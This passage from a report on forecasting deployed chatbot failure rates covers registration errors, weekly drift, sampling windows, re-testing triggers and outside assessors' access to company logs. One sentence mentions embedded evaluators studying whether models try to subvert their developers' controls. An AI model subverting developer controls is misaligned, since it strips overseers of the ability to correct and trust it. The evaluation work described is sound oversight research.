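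Input errors weakened the April result against Challenging Prompts, which would otherwise have been strong evidence. After seeing the outcomes, the team found the mistake described earlier in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, as well as a copying error. The registration listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rates look like a much worse forecast than they were. Correcting that one number turned the replay's average advantage over those rates into a small disadvantage.

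The corrected version is the best description of how the methods performed on GPT-5.4, but it can't confirm the registered hypotheses, because people who know the results may look harder for some mistakes than for others. A developer can reduce this problem by registering the raw counts and the scoring code along with the forecasts, and by testing the code on made-up outcomes first.

### Drift within a deployment

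A correct failure rate can go out of date if users send different queries or the company changes the model or its serving conditions. A new grader can change the measured rate even if nothing else has changed. Zhao therefore recommends separate version records for the service, the operational profile and the grader.

Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly failure rates varied within the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments with how much they changed from one deployment to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median variation between successive deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between deployments was larger, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

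Some of the weekly variation is probably chance. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations from seven and a half weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if they were spread evenly. A failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice in a typical week.

OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so the variation may not come from a change in users' queries. If the queries did change, replaying recent ones should give a better forecast. If a new system prompt changed the failure rate, recent queries won't help unless the replay also uses the new prompt. A developer could separate these causes by replaying queries from each week with the same model and system prompt. Any variation beyond chance would then come from the queries.

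### Recent or longer windows

Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to cover more kinds of use and reduce the effect of seasonal changes. They now suspect that the most recent traffic would have given better forecasts. But a shorter period gives a small service fewer responses to sample from.

Suppose a service can test 25,000 responses from each of the last eight weeks. The failure rate has risen steadily from 20 to 34 per 100,000, and it will be 36 next week. The table shows how well three windows predict that rate. The typical error combines the bias and the standard error.

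| Window | Average rate | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last eight weeks | 27 | −9 | 3.7 | 9.7 |
| Last four weeks | 31 | −5 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Last week | 34 | −2 | 11.7 | 11.8 |

Four weeks works best here. A larger service could reduce the typical error to about 4.6 by drawing all 200,000 responses from the last week, but that week may contain a holiday or an unusual news story. A sensible compromise is to base the main estimate on the last few weeks and check older logs for seasonal queries missing from the recent sample.

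### When to measure again

Past traffic contains no uses of a new tool, but the company can first give the tool to a small random group of customers and measure failures in their conversations.

World events can change a failure rate even when the service stays the same. Suppose a public controversy raises the share of requests for sources from 5% to 15%. If the failure rate for each kind of query doesn't change, the phone company's overall rate rises from 24.5 to 53.5 per 100,000. The company can calculate this from the new shares without running the model again. But the model may also fail more often on questions about events it didn't learn about in training, and the company has to test for that separately.

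Users adapt too, but new users may change the inputs more, as they did in the Bing Copilot data. Across the features that Hicke and Tomlinson studied, changes in the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individual users' histories. A company should therefore take a fresh sample after a surge of new customers, even if its existing customers seem to be behaving as before.

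The phone company could include these triggers in its record:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version or decoding settings | Repeat the full test |
| New system prompt, filter or tool | Rerun the 20,000 requests for sources, and repeat the full test if the failure rate changes by more than chance would explain |
| Requests for sources exceed 8% of use | Update the weights and publish the new rate |
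| New customers send more than a fifth of messages | Draw new queries |
| The excluded share moves more than 5 points from 26% | Publish the new share and draw new queries |
| New grader or grading instructions | Grade the old responses again and report both results |
| At least 21 failures in a monthly sample of 50,000 responses | Investigate and repeat the full test |

The limit of 8% is roughly where the calculated failure rate would rise above the published interval. If nothing had changed, the monthly sample would contain about 12 failures. A limit of 21 failures would cause a false alarm about once in 70 months. If the failure rate doubled, the chance of detecting it in any given month would be about 79%.

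The record also needs an expiry date, because the company may not notice every change. The ChatGPT-5 API results reversed within two months under the same model name, so a rate can become outdated quickly.

### Who can check private evidence

A public registry lets outsiders check when a company made its forecast, but not whether the company counted the outcomes correctly. Checking the count requires access to the logs, or help from someone who has it.

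Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors more access to their internal work in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data. This redaction rule doesn't establish that METR can read users' conversations.

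Even with good access, an assessor may be unable to publish the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, though it covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research rather than how often its models fail. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers could see that redactions had affected the report, but they couldn't check the underlying evidence.

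OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The company's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), describes the initial focus as alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. For example, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to the company's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This work could reveal serious problems, but it wouldn't check a failure rate for ChatGPT users.

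The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* cover selected evaluations and transcripts from training and evaluation runs but don't mention user conversations. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could keep it from publishing a check on a forecast until the model is released.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of real use. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. Aggregates can't show whether a grader judged a particular response correctly. But if they include the share of each kind of query, outsiders can use those shares to weight failure rates from their own tests.

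For a fuller check, an assessor could work inside the company's secure systems to draw the random sample, count the excluded traffic and run a second grader. The assessor could then publish the counts without releasing any conversations.
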